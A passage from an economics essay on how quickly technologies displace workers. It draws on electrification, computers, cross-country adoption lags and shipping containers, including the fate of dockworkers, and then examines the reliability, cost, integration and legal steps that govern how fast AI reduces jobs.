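| 1889–1899 | 0.3% to 5% | 0.30 | 15 years |
| 1899–1909 | 5% to 25% | 0.18 | 24 years |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | 0.12 | 36 years |
| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | 0.11 | 38 years |

A forecaster in 1899 who assumed that the pace of the previous ten years would continue would have expected electric motors to reach a 90% share by 1916. Their share was only 53% in 1919. This mistake is easy to make with any technology that starts from almost nothing, because the first users are the ones with the most to gain. Printers had good reasons to adopt motors early, but their adoption was a poor guide to what a steel mill would do.

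Some of the slowdown may come from assuming that the share was heading for 100%. Jovanovic and Rousseau saw a plateau by about 1929. If the final share were 85%, for example, the first decade would still be the fastest, at 0.30, but the speeds for the last three decades would be 0.19, 0.14 and 0.19, with no clear trend. The length would be about 25 years. This estimate depends on the final level, which nobody knew at the time.

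Manufacturing industries mostly electrified over the same period. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared 15 manufacturing sectors and found that nearly all of them adopted electricity rapidly between 1899 and 1919, and that those using the most in 1890 were still among the leaders in the 1930s. The length of electrification therefore seems to reflect how long each industry took more than differences in when industries started.

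### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had been buying computers for decades, but productivity growth had fallen. David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988, and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996.

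David lists three explanations that economists had offered: the statistics were missing real gains, people had oversold computers, or the gains would be large but slow to arrive. The first is partly true. Output is hard to measure in industries such as finance and construction, and these industries had grown. David and a co-author estimated that this could explain at most 12% of the slowdown in output per hour, even on extreme assumptions. Official price indexes also tend to add new products late, after their steepest price falls. Computers made it easier for firms to launch new products, so they may have made their own effects harder to measure.

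David favored the third explanation but thought the other two contributed. A new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, laws and forms of organization, and people usually take decades to put them all in place. In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), David had already urged economists to judge computers over a suitably long period.

Productivity growth picked up from 1997, and by 2000 output per hour was rising by around 2% a year. David noted that many economists were still waiting to see if the faster growth would last. Five years later, Jovanovic and Rousseau thought that the effect of computers was at last visible in the productivity figures. ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank, credits information technology with more than half of American productivity growth since the late 20th century.

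Jovanovic and Rousseau use the same 1% rule to date the arrival of electricity to 1894 and of information technology to 1971, when Intel introduced its first microprocessor. By that dating, productivity growth rose 25 years after electricity arrived and 26 years after information technology did. The match is striking, but it rests on two cases, and the end of mass immigration helps to explain the timing of the rise after electricity.

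Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern of disappointment followed by gains the productivity J-curve. In a working paper quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2019), they argue that firms can realize the potential of a general-purpose technology only after making large investments, which are often missing from the statistics, and rethinking how they organize production.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It takes 10 of them off production to redesign the work and train the others. Output drops to 90 with the same 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The 10 workers are creating a valuable new way of working, but the statistics don't count it as output. When they finish, the firm makes 120 units a year, and measured productivity rises by a third. The statistics understate productivity during the investment and overstate its growth afterwards,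 because part of the later output comes from the uncounted work.

Because of the J-curve, productivity figures are a poor guide to how far a labor transition has progressed. Flat productivity could mean that AI is having little effect or that firms are halfway through a costly reorganization. A firm may need more staff than before while it reorganizes, so if many firms reorganize at the same time, job losses could come late and close together.

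### Did computers spread faster than electricity?

Jovanovic and Rousseau found that computers spread more slowly than electricity, contrary to the common view that each new technology spreads faster than the last. Electric motors had finished spreading through American factories 35 years after their arrival date. In 2003, 32 years after the equivalent date for computers, the share of computer equipment and software in the stock of business capital was still climbing. Computers also spread less evenly across industries. By 1975, a tenth of the 62 industries studied had computing shares above 5%, while others made little use of computers until after 1985.

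The two measures aren't quite comparable. Electricity's share of horsepower could approach 100%, while nobody expects computers to make up most of a nation's capital, which includes its buildings and vehicles. Jovanovic and Rousseau compare the shapes of the two curves rather than their heights. The gap was smaller among households, where personal computers spread about as fast as electrical connections had. Nearly 70% of American homes had electricity in 1929.

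It is surprising that computers did not spread clearly faster than electricity, because their price fell much more. Relative to other consumer prices, electricity became about 10 times cheaper over the 20th century, and computers about 10,000 times cheaper in four decades. Computer buyers also didn't have to wait for a utility to run a cable down their road. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that falling prices may themselves have slowed adoption, because a buyer who waits a year gets a much better machine. They also think households found computers hard to learn to use. Faster improvement gives buyers more reason to wait, and it doesn't remove the difficulty of learning. This is evidence against assuming that rapid progress in AI will produce an equally rapid transition.

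### When a technology arrives, and how much people use it

The broadest evidence on the pace of new technologies comes from the economist Diego Comin and several co-authors. They distinguish the adoption lag, the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, from the intensity of use, which is how much the country uses it after it arrives.

*The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* illustrates the idea by plotting landline telephone calls, relative to total output, in the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The six lines look like one curve shifted sideways and up or down. A sideways shift means that telephones arrived later, and a downward shift means that people use them less. The paper estimates the lag from how sharply a country's curve bends. Use grows fastest just after a technology arrives, so a curve that is still bending sharply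 suggests a recent arrival.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, applied this method to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years. The lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years around an average of 47 in their 2008 draft. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation and differences between countries only 18%, so the average for past technologies is a weak guide to a new one.

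In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (2013), Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how much the two groups use them has widened. A later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), covers 25 technologies and 139 countries. The blog post *Technologies and their diffusion* (2018) quotes the paper's main averages, an adoption lag of 42 years and an intensity of use in non-Western countries at 47% of the Western level.

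The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, has since extended this work to mobile networks and green energy. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, cover 31 technologies and get an average lag of 41 years. Developing countries use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced economies, although for 4G the figure is 135%. Some of the average lags are:

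| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

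Lags are clearly getting shorter, despite the slow green technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate that they shrink by 67% for every century later that a technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn find that lags have been shortening for two centuries, so the trend began before the digital revolution.

The most recent numbers probably exaggerate the speed-up. The data stop in 2023, so they can't include a 4G lag longer than 14 years, and the average leaves out countries that take longer than that. The figures for 2G, 3G and 4G also count people who live within reach of a network, rather than people who use it. The estimates met the researchers' standards for only 57% of country-technology pairs.

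The larger problem for forecasting a labor transition is that the method doesn't measure how long one lasts. The lag corresponds roughly to the wait before the transition starts, and the intensity to its size. The method assumes that each technology follows the same curve in every country, so it doesn't estimate whether some countries move along the curve faster than others. The curve also has no end. In the model, use keeps rising as the economy grows, so there is no 90% point to measure. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow a logistic path when measured by how intensively people use them as well as by how many people do.

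This explains how Comin's results can fit with those of Jovanovic and Rousseau. Personal computers reached the average country 14 years after their invention, compared with 49 for electricity, but they spread more slowly than electricity inside the United States. Technologies now arrive much sooner after they are invented, but there is no similar evidence that they then spread faster within a country. The closest evidence comes from Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, who found that gaps between countries in the use of a technology have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. But this means that followers are catching up with the leaders sooner, which could happen even if the leaders take as long as they did before.

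The arrival lag has nearly vanished for AI. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's generative AI traffic at launch and around 25% a month later. If lawyers in Nairobi and New York can open the same chatbot on the same day, the differences between their countries will come almost entirely from how much people use it and what they reorganize around it.

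### Using adoption to forecast job loss

All these studies measure adoption or productivity, not the number of jobs a technology displaced. The closest measure is Devine's table of total hours worked in manufacturing, which covers managers and clerks as well as production workers. Total hours rose by 74% from 1899 to 1919, while electricity's share of factory power rose from under 5% to 53%. In the 1920s, hours fell by 5% while output grew by 64%.

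The labor savings were still large. At 1919 productivity, factories would have needed 72% more hours to make what they made in 1929. Demand grew enough to offset nearly all of these savings. If demand for what AI helps to produce grows as much, a transition in which AI is adopted quickly might involve few net job losses. Displacement would still be substantial, because it is a gross count.

The timing of the savings is more worrying. Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten, so most of the saving in labor came in the second half of electrification, in about a third of the time that adoption took. Higher wages explain part of this, and improvements with little connection to electricity probably do too. Still, 31 years of adoption can contain a much shorter period in which firms need far fewer workers for each unit of output. If demand had not grown,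 a forecaster who used 31 years as the length of the labor transition would have been too optimistic about the 1920s.

AI may also differ from electricity in ways that affect how long the labor transition lasts. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* stresses that each general-purpose technology brings a distinct benefit, such as power from steam or easier communication from the internet.

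Electrification was slow largely because of buildings, machine tools and power stations. Most office work has no comparable equipment to replace, which favors a faster transition for AI, though the same was true of computers. Davidson gave a better reason to expect AI to be faster. Very capable AI could itself help people overcome the barriers to using it, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign a factory. How much this shortens the transition depends on whether the slow part is the design work, which AI could do, or getting managers, unions and regulators to agree to the changes.

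The cases are also skewed toward successful technologies. Fink and colleagues included only major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, and economists return to electricity because it changed so much. A technology that stalled at a fifth of its market never reached a 90% point, so it drops out of the record. Including the failures would lower the estimated chance that a given technology has a large effect, but we would still learn little about how long the successful ones take.

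Relying on famous technologies may make transitions look slower than they usually are. People remember the technologies that changed the whole economy, but a quick replacement of one machine by another, like the railways' switch from steam locomotives, rarely counts as a revolution, even if it puts a whole occupation out of work. The 25 to 35 years for electricity are therefore a reasonable first guess for how long AI takes to spread through the economy, but they may be much too long for a single occupation. Shipping containers are a closer parallel for a single occupation because they directly replaced the work of loading ships by hand.

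## Shipping containers: a slow start and a fast spread

Before containers, gangs of dockworkers loaded most goods by hand, as separate sacks, barrels, bales and crates. Workers could handle this "breakbulk" cargo a dozen times between the factory and the customer. With a container, the manufacturer packs a metal box once, and cranes move it between truck, train and ship without anyone opening it. Containers therefore replaced most of one occupation's work, and there are good records of both their spread and the job losses.

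### Ten years at home, then the world

*Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2013) describes how the trucking entrepreneur Malcolm McLean sent a converted tanker with 58 containers from Newark to Houston in April 1956. Customers soon placed orders for the return trip. By 1959 a purpose-built crane could move 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times what a gang of dockworkers averaged. Even so, many transport analysts thought containers would remain a niche technology.

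For about ten years they seemed to be right. Rua's *Diffusion of Containerization* (2014) uses shipping yearbooks to date the first container port in each of 145 countries, and collects cargo figures for 684 ports. Until 1965 only the United States and Australia used containers, and only for domestic trade. Services across the Atlantic began in 1966, and the international standard for containers followed in 1967. Half of the countries had a container port 20 years after the first voyage, and almost 90% had one by 1983. Using estimates by Comin and Hobijn, Rua compares those 20 years with 79 for freight railways, 44 for cars, 42 for air freight and 35 for trucks.

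The 20 years include the decade of domestic shipping, so they combine the wait before containers began to spread with part of the spread itself. A logistic curve that passes 50% in 1976 and 90% in 1983 has a speed κ of about 0.31 and passes 10% in about 1969. Containers therefore took about 13 years to reach 10% and about 14 more to go from 10% to 90%.

Individual countries went faster. Bernhofen and colleagues measured the share of containerizable trade that moved in containers in Britain and Japan, two island economies that traded almost entirely by sea. Britain's share rose from 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973. Japan opened its first container port three years after Britain, and its share rose from 20% in 1970 to 80% in 1976, so its transition started three years later but took the same time. On a logistic curve heading for 100%, six years from 20% to 80% implies a length of about 9.5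 years. Britain's share then stayed near 80%, so if that was close to its ceiling, the length was shorter.

Two rich island countries are a small sample, and both began after American companies had spent a decade working out the cranes, ships and terminals. But they are a clear example of transitions that started at different times and lasted equally long. Containers also show how little a slow start can reveal about later spread. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first decade of electric motors would have overestimated the speed of electrification, while one who extrapolated from container use in 1965 would have greatly underestimated its growth.

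### Why the spread was so fast

Much of the delay came from the lack of a standard container size. Each shipping line chose a size that suited its own cargo and routes. McLean's company, Sea-Land, used 35-foot containers because that was the longest load American highways allowed, while its competitor Matson used 24-foot ones. A manufacturer that received parts through one line and shipped its goods with the other couldn't reuse the containers.

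In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board set standard lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, and limited construction subsidies to ships designed for them. According to Bernhofen and colleagues, the International Organization for Standardization adopted those lengths in 1964, along with some smaller sizes that Europeans wanted, and settled rules on strength and lifting in 1965. Rua dates the approval of the full standard to 1967, after six years of negotiation. With a common standard, a port could buy one kind of crane and serve any ship, and leasing companies could rent the same boxes to everyone.

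Rua's model explains the rest with fixed costs and network effects. Containers cost less per ton to ship, but a firm had to reorganize its warehouses, inventory and deliveries to use them. It gains by switching only if

saving per ton × tons shipped > extra fixed cost

A study in the 1960s put the cost of shipping beer from Newark to Miami at $4 a ton as loose cargo and 25 cents a ton in containers, a saving of $3.75 a ton. Suppose containers add $30,000 a year to a brewer's fixed costs. The brewer gains by switching if it ships more than 8,000 tons a year. If leasing and standard sizes cut the added fixed cost to $7,500, the threshold drops to 2,000 tons, and many smaller brewers switch too.

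Countries faced a similar calculation, but theirs also depended on their trading partners, because a container port is useful only for trade with places that also have one. Each new port therefore made the next one more profitable. Rua estimates that when the share of a country's trading partners with container ports was one standard deviation higher, the country moved about three times as much of its cargo in containers. Some poorer countries, including Colombia, India, Nigeria and the Philippines, had container ports before 1971, which Rua attributes to their trade with the early adopters.

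Network effects are one reason the container's speed may be a poor guide to AI's. An insurer can use AI to process claims whether or not its customers and suppliers use it, so other firms' adoption gives it less incentive to follow. The insurer also doesn't have to wait for them, which removes one cause of the container's slow start.

### Ports came before users

Rua also finds that firms took up containers much more slowly than countries built ports for them. The share of the world's general cargo shipped in containers grew slowly for most of the 1970s, and its growth sped up only toward the end of the decade, after about half of countries had a container port.

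Fixed costs also explain this. One large customer complained of returning an empty container and then waiting a day or more for the same shipping line to deliver another. At first, shipping lines also offered only whole containers, so a small manufacturer had to find enough goods to fill one. Services that combined several customers' goods in one container became available in the 1980s, but they were still expensive.

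This differs from the six years in Britain and Japan because the two studies measure different things. Bernhofen and colleagues counted only products that German engineers judged suitable for containers in 1968, in two rich countries. Rua counts all general cargo and includes many countries with smaller firms and worse inland transport. A country's railways made a large difference in Rua's estimates, because a container saves the most when it can continue inland without being unpacked.

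For a labor transition, use by firms is the measure that matters. Opening a container port displaced nobody until exporters sent containers through it.

### The work that disappeared

Once containers arrived, they greatly reduced the labor needed on the docks. Bernhofen and colleagues cite the consultancy McKinsey's finding that a dockworker in Britain and Europe handled 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 tons an hour at a container terminal by 1970–71. A port would have needed almost 18 times as much cargo to keep its dockworkers busy. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* reports a similar change on the American West Coast, where containers cut the labor needed for one ship from 11,088 hours to about 850.

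The Port of New York and New Jersey and Great Britain eventually lost similar shares of their dockworker jobs. The port employed 35,000 dockworkers in the 1950s and later about 3,500, according to Capital & Main. El-Sahli and Upward (2017), in *Off the Waterfront*, find that Great Britain lost more than 90% of its dockworker jobs between 1961 and 2001.

But dock jobs disappeared far more slowly than the work did. El-Sahli and Upward put the number of British dockworkers in 1971 at about 43,000, roughly two-thirds of the 1961 figure, and it fell by almost half over the next ten years. By the government's count, about 13,400 were left in early 1989. Together, these figures imply that a tenth of the eventual job losses had happened by the mid-1960s and nine-tenths by about 1989. That span is more than 20 years, compared with less than 10 for British cargo. The estimate is rough because it combines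 censuses with port registers, but the gap is too big to be an artifact.

### How the unions bargained

Dockworkers could stop a country's trade by going on strike, and their unions used this power in different ways.

On the American West Coast, the dockworkers' union accepted mechanization in exchange for benefits and guaranteed pay. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers introduce any labor-saving machine and stop hiring "unnecessary men". Employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to an existing $1.5 million fund, for a total of $29 million. The fund paid for retirement and other benefits and guaranteed registered dockworkers a minimum number of paid hours a week. The guarantee covered work lost to machines or new methods, but not work lost to a slump in trade.

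The guarantee covered workers who were already fully registered, "minus attrition". As they retired or died, nobody took their places, so the number of guaranteed incomes shrank. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, roughly seven times what employers put into the fund.

The agreement may even have sped up mechanization. By 1963 the union was complaining that employers were making people work harder instead of buying machines, and it demanded forklifts and faster mechanization, according to Air Freight News. But as Marc Levinson, who wrote a history of the container, points out in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (2012), nobody in 1960 could foresee that computers would take over the planning and record-keeping that dockworkers also did. Disputes over that work were still causing strikes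 at Californian ports in 2012.

The East Coast union resisted automation for longer. It eventually won a guaranteed annual income, which topped up wages and unemployment benefits to a fixed minimum, as the federal appeals judge Mahoney explained in a ruling on the plan. Marc Levinson writes that a tax on containers was still funding it in New York in 2005. Theofanis, Boile and Laventhal write in *Trends in global port operations and their influence on port labor* (2009) that the port had closed its register to new workers by 1969. That year the union also claimed the work of packing and unpacking many types of container within 50 miles of a port. Containers had largely ended the need to do this work on the docks, so the union tried to keep it as it moved inland.

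Britain protected dockworkers' jobs through the law. The National Dock Labour Scheme of 1947 created a register of dockworkers and reserved dock work for them in the ports it covered. It also paid them for turning up when there was nothing to load. In 1967 a revised scheme replaced daily hiring with permanent employment. A 1972 agreement ruled out compulsory redundancy, so employers could reduce the number of dockworkers only by paying them to leave. If a port employer went bankrupt, another had to take on its dockworkers.

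Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the scheme in July 1989. By 13 October, employers had made 3,938 of the 9,221 registered dockworkers redundant, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. A year later, the ports of Aberdeen, Ardrossan, Ayr and Barry had dismissed or given notice to all of theirs (Hansard, 1990). The speed of these cuts suggests that the guarantee had been protecting many jobs. Compensation of up to £35,000, half of it paid by the government, also made the cuts easier, and some employers probably hurried because the maximum was due to fall in 1991.

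### What happened to the dockworkers

El-Sahli and Upward followed individual dockworkers from 1971 to 2011, using linked census records for about 1% of the population of England and Wales. The sample contained 397 dockworkers, all men. The researchers matched 361 of these men with 11,886 manual workers outside transport who were similar in age, education, skill level, region and local unemployment in 1971, and compared the two groups at each census.

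| Outcome | Dockworkers | Similar men |
|---|---|---|
| In work, 1981 | 73% | 67% |
| Unemployed, 1981 | 5% | 12% |
| In work, 1991 | 40% | 41% |
| In work, 2001 | 33% | 27% |
| In work, 2011 | 16% | 17% |
| Changed occupation, 1971–81 | 46% | 70% |
| Changed occupation, 1981–91 | 71% | 60% |

While the guarantee lasted, dockworkers were less likely than similar men to lose their jobs or change occupation. After it ended, many changed occupation, but they were about as likely as similar men to be working. The differences in 1981 and in changes of occupation are statistically clear, while the later differences in employment are small enough to be chance. Dockworkers were also no more likely than the other men to move house or die early.

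El-Sahli and Upward conclude that job protection can reduce the harm from a sudden technological change, not merely postpone it. Age is probably part of the reason. The matched dockworkers were 43 on average in 1971, so the typical one was about 61 and close to retirement when the scheme ended, after almost 20 years of protection.

The census doesn't record pay, so it can't show whether dockworkers, who earned about 30% more than the average man in the mid-1960s, kept working for much less money. The sample also misses anyone who left the docks before 1971. The standard of comparison is low because unskilled men in general did badly in these decades, which is why LSE Business Review's *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (2017) describes the dockworkers as having done "no worse" rather than well.

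The other port workers in the sample had no guarantee, yet they were about as likely to be in work as similar men until 2011, when they were 7 percentage points less likely. The guarantee may therefore deserve less of the credit, but these workers are an imperfect test because containers eliminated much less of their work. Coal miners fared worse. El-Sahli and Upward cite a study by Fieldhouse and Hollywood, which found that only a third of the men who were miners in 1981 had jobs in 1991, compared with half of other men of the same age. Politics and long-run economic decline closed the mines, so this isn't a clean test either, but it shows what can happen when an occupation collapses within a few years.

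The places that depended on ports did worse than the dockworkers. El-Sahli and Upward compared employment rates in districts with and without a major port. Relative to 1961, port districts had fallen behind the others by 4.3 percentage points by 1991, 5.2 points by 2001 and 4.1 points by 2011. They may have declined for other reasons too, such as the kinds of factories they had.

If the people who worked there in 1971 were mostly no worse off than similar people elsewhere, much of the loss probably fell on those who came later. Dock work had the lowest rate of new entrants among 36 manual occupations between 1971 and 1981. Young men in Liverpool who would once have followed their fathers onto the docks never had a dock job to lose, so redundancy counts don't include them.

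### Who paid for the longer transition

The guarantees lengthened the transition for workers but not for the technology. The clearest evidence comes from Tilbury, downriver from London, where the union refused to handle container ships from January 1968 to April 1970. The ban delayed that port, but shipping lines used others, and it fell in the middle of the six years in which containers went from 20% to 80% of suitable British trade.

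Felixstowe, on the east coast, benefited most. The scheme covered only ports that had handled significant cargo just after the war, so Felixstowe was exempt and could hire freely. In 1967 it had about 400 port workers, while London and Tilbury had 38,600. Within a few years Felixstowe was Britain's largest container port. London's docks, apart from Tilbury, closed between 1967 and 1983, and the port districts of East London lost about 150,000 jobs, a fifth of the total, from 1966 to 1976.

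The government and the opposition disagreed sharply over how much of this was the scheme's fault. Announcing its abolition, the employment secretary, Norman Fowler, told the House of Commons that companies avoided investing in scheme ports for fear that its rules would apply to them, according to Hansard (1989). He said that since the early 1970s taxpayers had paid over £420 million for voluntary severance and another £350 million to keep some ports going. The opposition spokesman, Michael Meacher, replied that productivity in scheme ports had risen by 700% in 20 years and that employers were investing tens of millions of pounds in new terminals there.

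Geography would have moved much of the trade anyway. London's docks were hard for large ships to reach, and container ships save money by calling at fewer ports. Ships in the Australian trade loaded at 11 European ports in 1965 and at only three by 1972, one of which was Tilbury. Shipping lines also left New York City for better sites in New Jersey. A difference in job protection can't explain that move, because the same union represented dockworkers on both sides of the harbor. Marc Levinson's *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York* calls the lines' departure a major cause of the collapse of the city's industry between 1967 and 1975.

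However, the scheme probably did help decide which ports won, and the workers it protected were in the ports that lost. A similar guarantee for office workers whose jobs AI threatens could have the same weakness. If it covered only existing firms, new firms could take their customers, and unlike new ports, they wouldn't need deep water.

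## How AI gets from a capable model to fewer jobs, and how fast each step can go

Purpose-built cranes were moving containers by 1959, but most job losses at British docks came after 1970. In between, people had to agree on container sizes, build ports and bargain with unions. Similar steps lie between an AI model that can do some work and an employer who needs fewer people. AI has to do the work reliably and more cheaply than a worker, and physical work also requires robots. Firms have to fit AI into their business and stay within the law, and some will adopt it only when a competitor forces them to. Even then, the number of jobs depends on what else the workers do and how much more customers buy.

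According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, forecasts about AI and jobs vary widely partly because it is hard to predict how fast AI will spread and how well firms and workers will adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that AI's impact will be slow, even if AI keeps improving rapidly. A September 2025 guide to their argument, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a long series of causes and effects between better AI and its impact on society, with speed limits at every stage. A better model is therefore not evidence against their view.

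In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the case for a fast transition. They argue that AI able to replace people will beat AI that only assists them, because an assistant has to wait for the person it assists. They founded Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, and its business depends on their being right.

The two sides give similar dates. In 2025, according to the trade news site Outsource Accelerator, Barnett expected full automation to take 10 to 20 years, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected 20 to 30. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote from July, Narayanan expects AI to have fundamentally reorganized work in a couple of decades. Mechanize's founders think people will have nothing left to do, while Narayanan thinks they will steer the machines. None of these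 forecasts gives the length of the transition, because full automation in 2050 could end a transition that started in 2030 or in 2045.

### Reliability in real work

Narayanan considers an agent that scores 70% on a test. If it always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a firm can hand those tasks over. If it has a 30% chance of failing on any task, somebody has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks Narayanan's team examined distinguished between these cases.

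The team therefore measured whether agents give the same result each time, cope with small changes in their surroundings, detect their own failures, and fail in ways that people can repair. Across about 24 months of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can combine only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and doing work where mistakes have serious consequences.

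Small gains in reliability can make an AI agent much more likely to complete a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. AI doing an occupation's work could therefore go quickly from needing constant supervision to needing little.

In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) accepted that engineers had to keep agents on "a very short leash", but blamed a shortage of the right training data. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries a task many times and developers reward its successes. Erdil and colleagues thought the practice tasks were too simple, like learning software engineering without the internet or any chance to work with more than two people. They expected agents trained in realistic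 simulated workplaces to become reliable and learn from their own mistakes. The hard part is grading, because software can check whether code passes tests, but it's much harder to judge whether an agent understood a customer who wasn't sure what to ask for.

Narayanan expects much of that learning to happen in real use instead. He argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows improvement, as it did for self-driving cars. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* analyzes this argument. If simulations are good enough, developers can solve most of the reliability problem before firms cut many jobs, and the transition will be shorter. If AI has to learn in real hospitals and law firms, reliability will improve only as adoption spreads, and each occupation will need its own early users first.

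OpenAI's staff still step in often on longer tasks, even though they have strong reasons to trust agents, which is evidence for some delay. But firms don't need perfect AI where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, so this step will take much longer in some occupations than in others.

### Cost, chips and power

A reliable agent saves a firm money only if its total cost, including checking its work and fixing its mistakes, is lower than a worker's. In their founding announcement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put total pay in the United States at around $18 trillion a year, or about $110,000 for each person in work. Suppose a job costs that much, and an agent needs $60,000 of computing to do it. Checking takes a quarter of a colleague's time, or $27,500, and mistakes cost $30,000. The agent then costs $117,500, more than the worker. If the price of computing halves, the total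 drops to $87,500 and the firm can save by switching. Halving the price again saves only $15,000 more, and checking and mistakes then make up almost four-fifths of the remaining cost. Cheaper computing can make the transition start much sooner, but reliability matters more later. Where wages are low, as with the Kenyan freelancers, computing has to get much cheaper before firms switch at all.

There must also be enough chips and electricity to run AI for every firm that wants it. Suppose these were the only limit, and the world's capacity to run AI grew by a fraction g each year. Going from enough capacity for 10% of the eventual displacement to enough for 90% means a ninefold increase, which takes

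length = ln 9 / ln(1 + g)

That is 3.2 years if capacity doubles every year and 8.4 years if it grows by 30% a year. Better algorithms count as growth here because they let the same chips do more work.

Companies have a financial incentive to expand capacity quickly, since one that earned 5% of what American workers are paid would take in $900 billion a year. Growth could still be slow, because nobody can copy a power station or a chip factory the way they can copy software, and AI developers want many of the same chips for their own research. Narayanan lists energy among the things governments should invest in because it becomes more valuable as automation spreads. But growth in capacity would have to fall to about 8% a year to stretch a transition to 30 years. A shortage of chips or power could plausibly add several years, but it's a poor explanation for a transition that takes a generation.

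### Fitting AI into a firm

Offices can install AI without the physical rebuilding that factories needed to replace line shafts with electric motors. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says AI is being adopted quickly partly because it runs on existing digital infrastructure and needs no special training. Erdil and colleagues go further and expect a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could do almost anything a person does at a computer. A firm could give it an account and a manager, as it would a new employee.

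*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the debate, cites Leopold Aschenbrenner for a stronger version of this argument, which Davidson also made. Very capable AI might adapt to each organization, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to its own use, so the slow spread of today's AI is a poor guide to how fast later systems will spread.

Narayanan answers that factory owners also wanted a "drop-in replacement" when they first swapped steam engines for electric motors, and that the swap didn't work. Narayanan expects AI to need similar changes in how people divide work, train staff and run whole industries. This "adaptation" stage takes decades, in Narayanan's view, and by July 2026 it had not really started even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI agents early.

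In business surveys that a researcher collected for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, managers blamed slow adoption on more ordinary obstacles: scattered and poor-quality data, computer systems that don't connect, and the difficulty of measuring what AI contributes. The researcher advises treating such surveys with some skepticism. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), an interview study, found charities and similar bodies stuck in long pilot phases. Eight interviewees described caution, uneven technical skills and decision-making that moved far more slowly than AI. These organizations struggle to hire AI engineers, so they probably adopt AI more slowly than a bank would.

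An AI agent can do some of this work, such as cleaning up a customer database or writing the software that links two systems, but it can't settle which department gives up its budget or who takes the blame for a mistake. AI companies have also begun to do installation work themselves. OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers" have worked with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers. This suggests that AI companies don't yet expect their models to handle installation alone, and that they will pay to speed it up.

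How much a firm must reorganize to replace workers with AI varies by job. A company that pays people to translate product manuals can send the text to an AI system and change almost nothing else, but a hospital ward can't remove one nurse's tasks without changing what several other people do. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives a rough idea of the difference. It projects that people will take 5 to 10 years to start dictating to AI instead of typing, but that institutions will take 15 to 30 years to make this their normal way of working, because they must rebuild their systems and keep records that satisfy lawyers and auditors. These figures come from a model and concern one skill, so they are weak evidence about job losses. But if firms can cut self-contained jobs in the first period and need the second for the rest, forecasts based on early layoffs will underestimate how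 long the transition lasts.

### Law, licensing and liability

Laws prohibit some uses of AI no matter how reliable it is. Narayanan notes that many of these laws exist for good reasons, but lawmakers will have to change them before the technology can spread, which can take a very long time. The guide to *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the mid-20th century although the problems this causes have become obvious.

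Liability can slow a firm down even where no law forbids using AI. An accountant who lets an agent prepare a tax return is still responsible for any errors, and so has to read the return. As long as reading it takes most of the time that preparing it used to take, the firm saves little labor.

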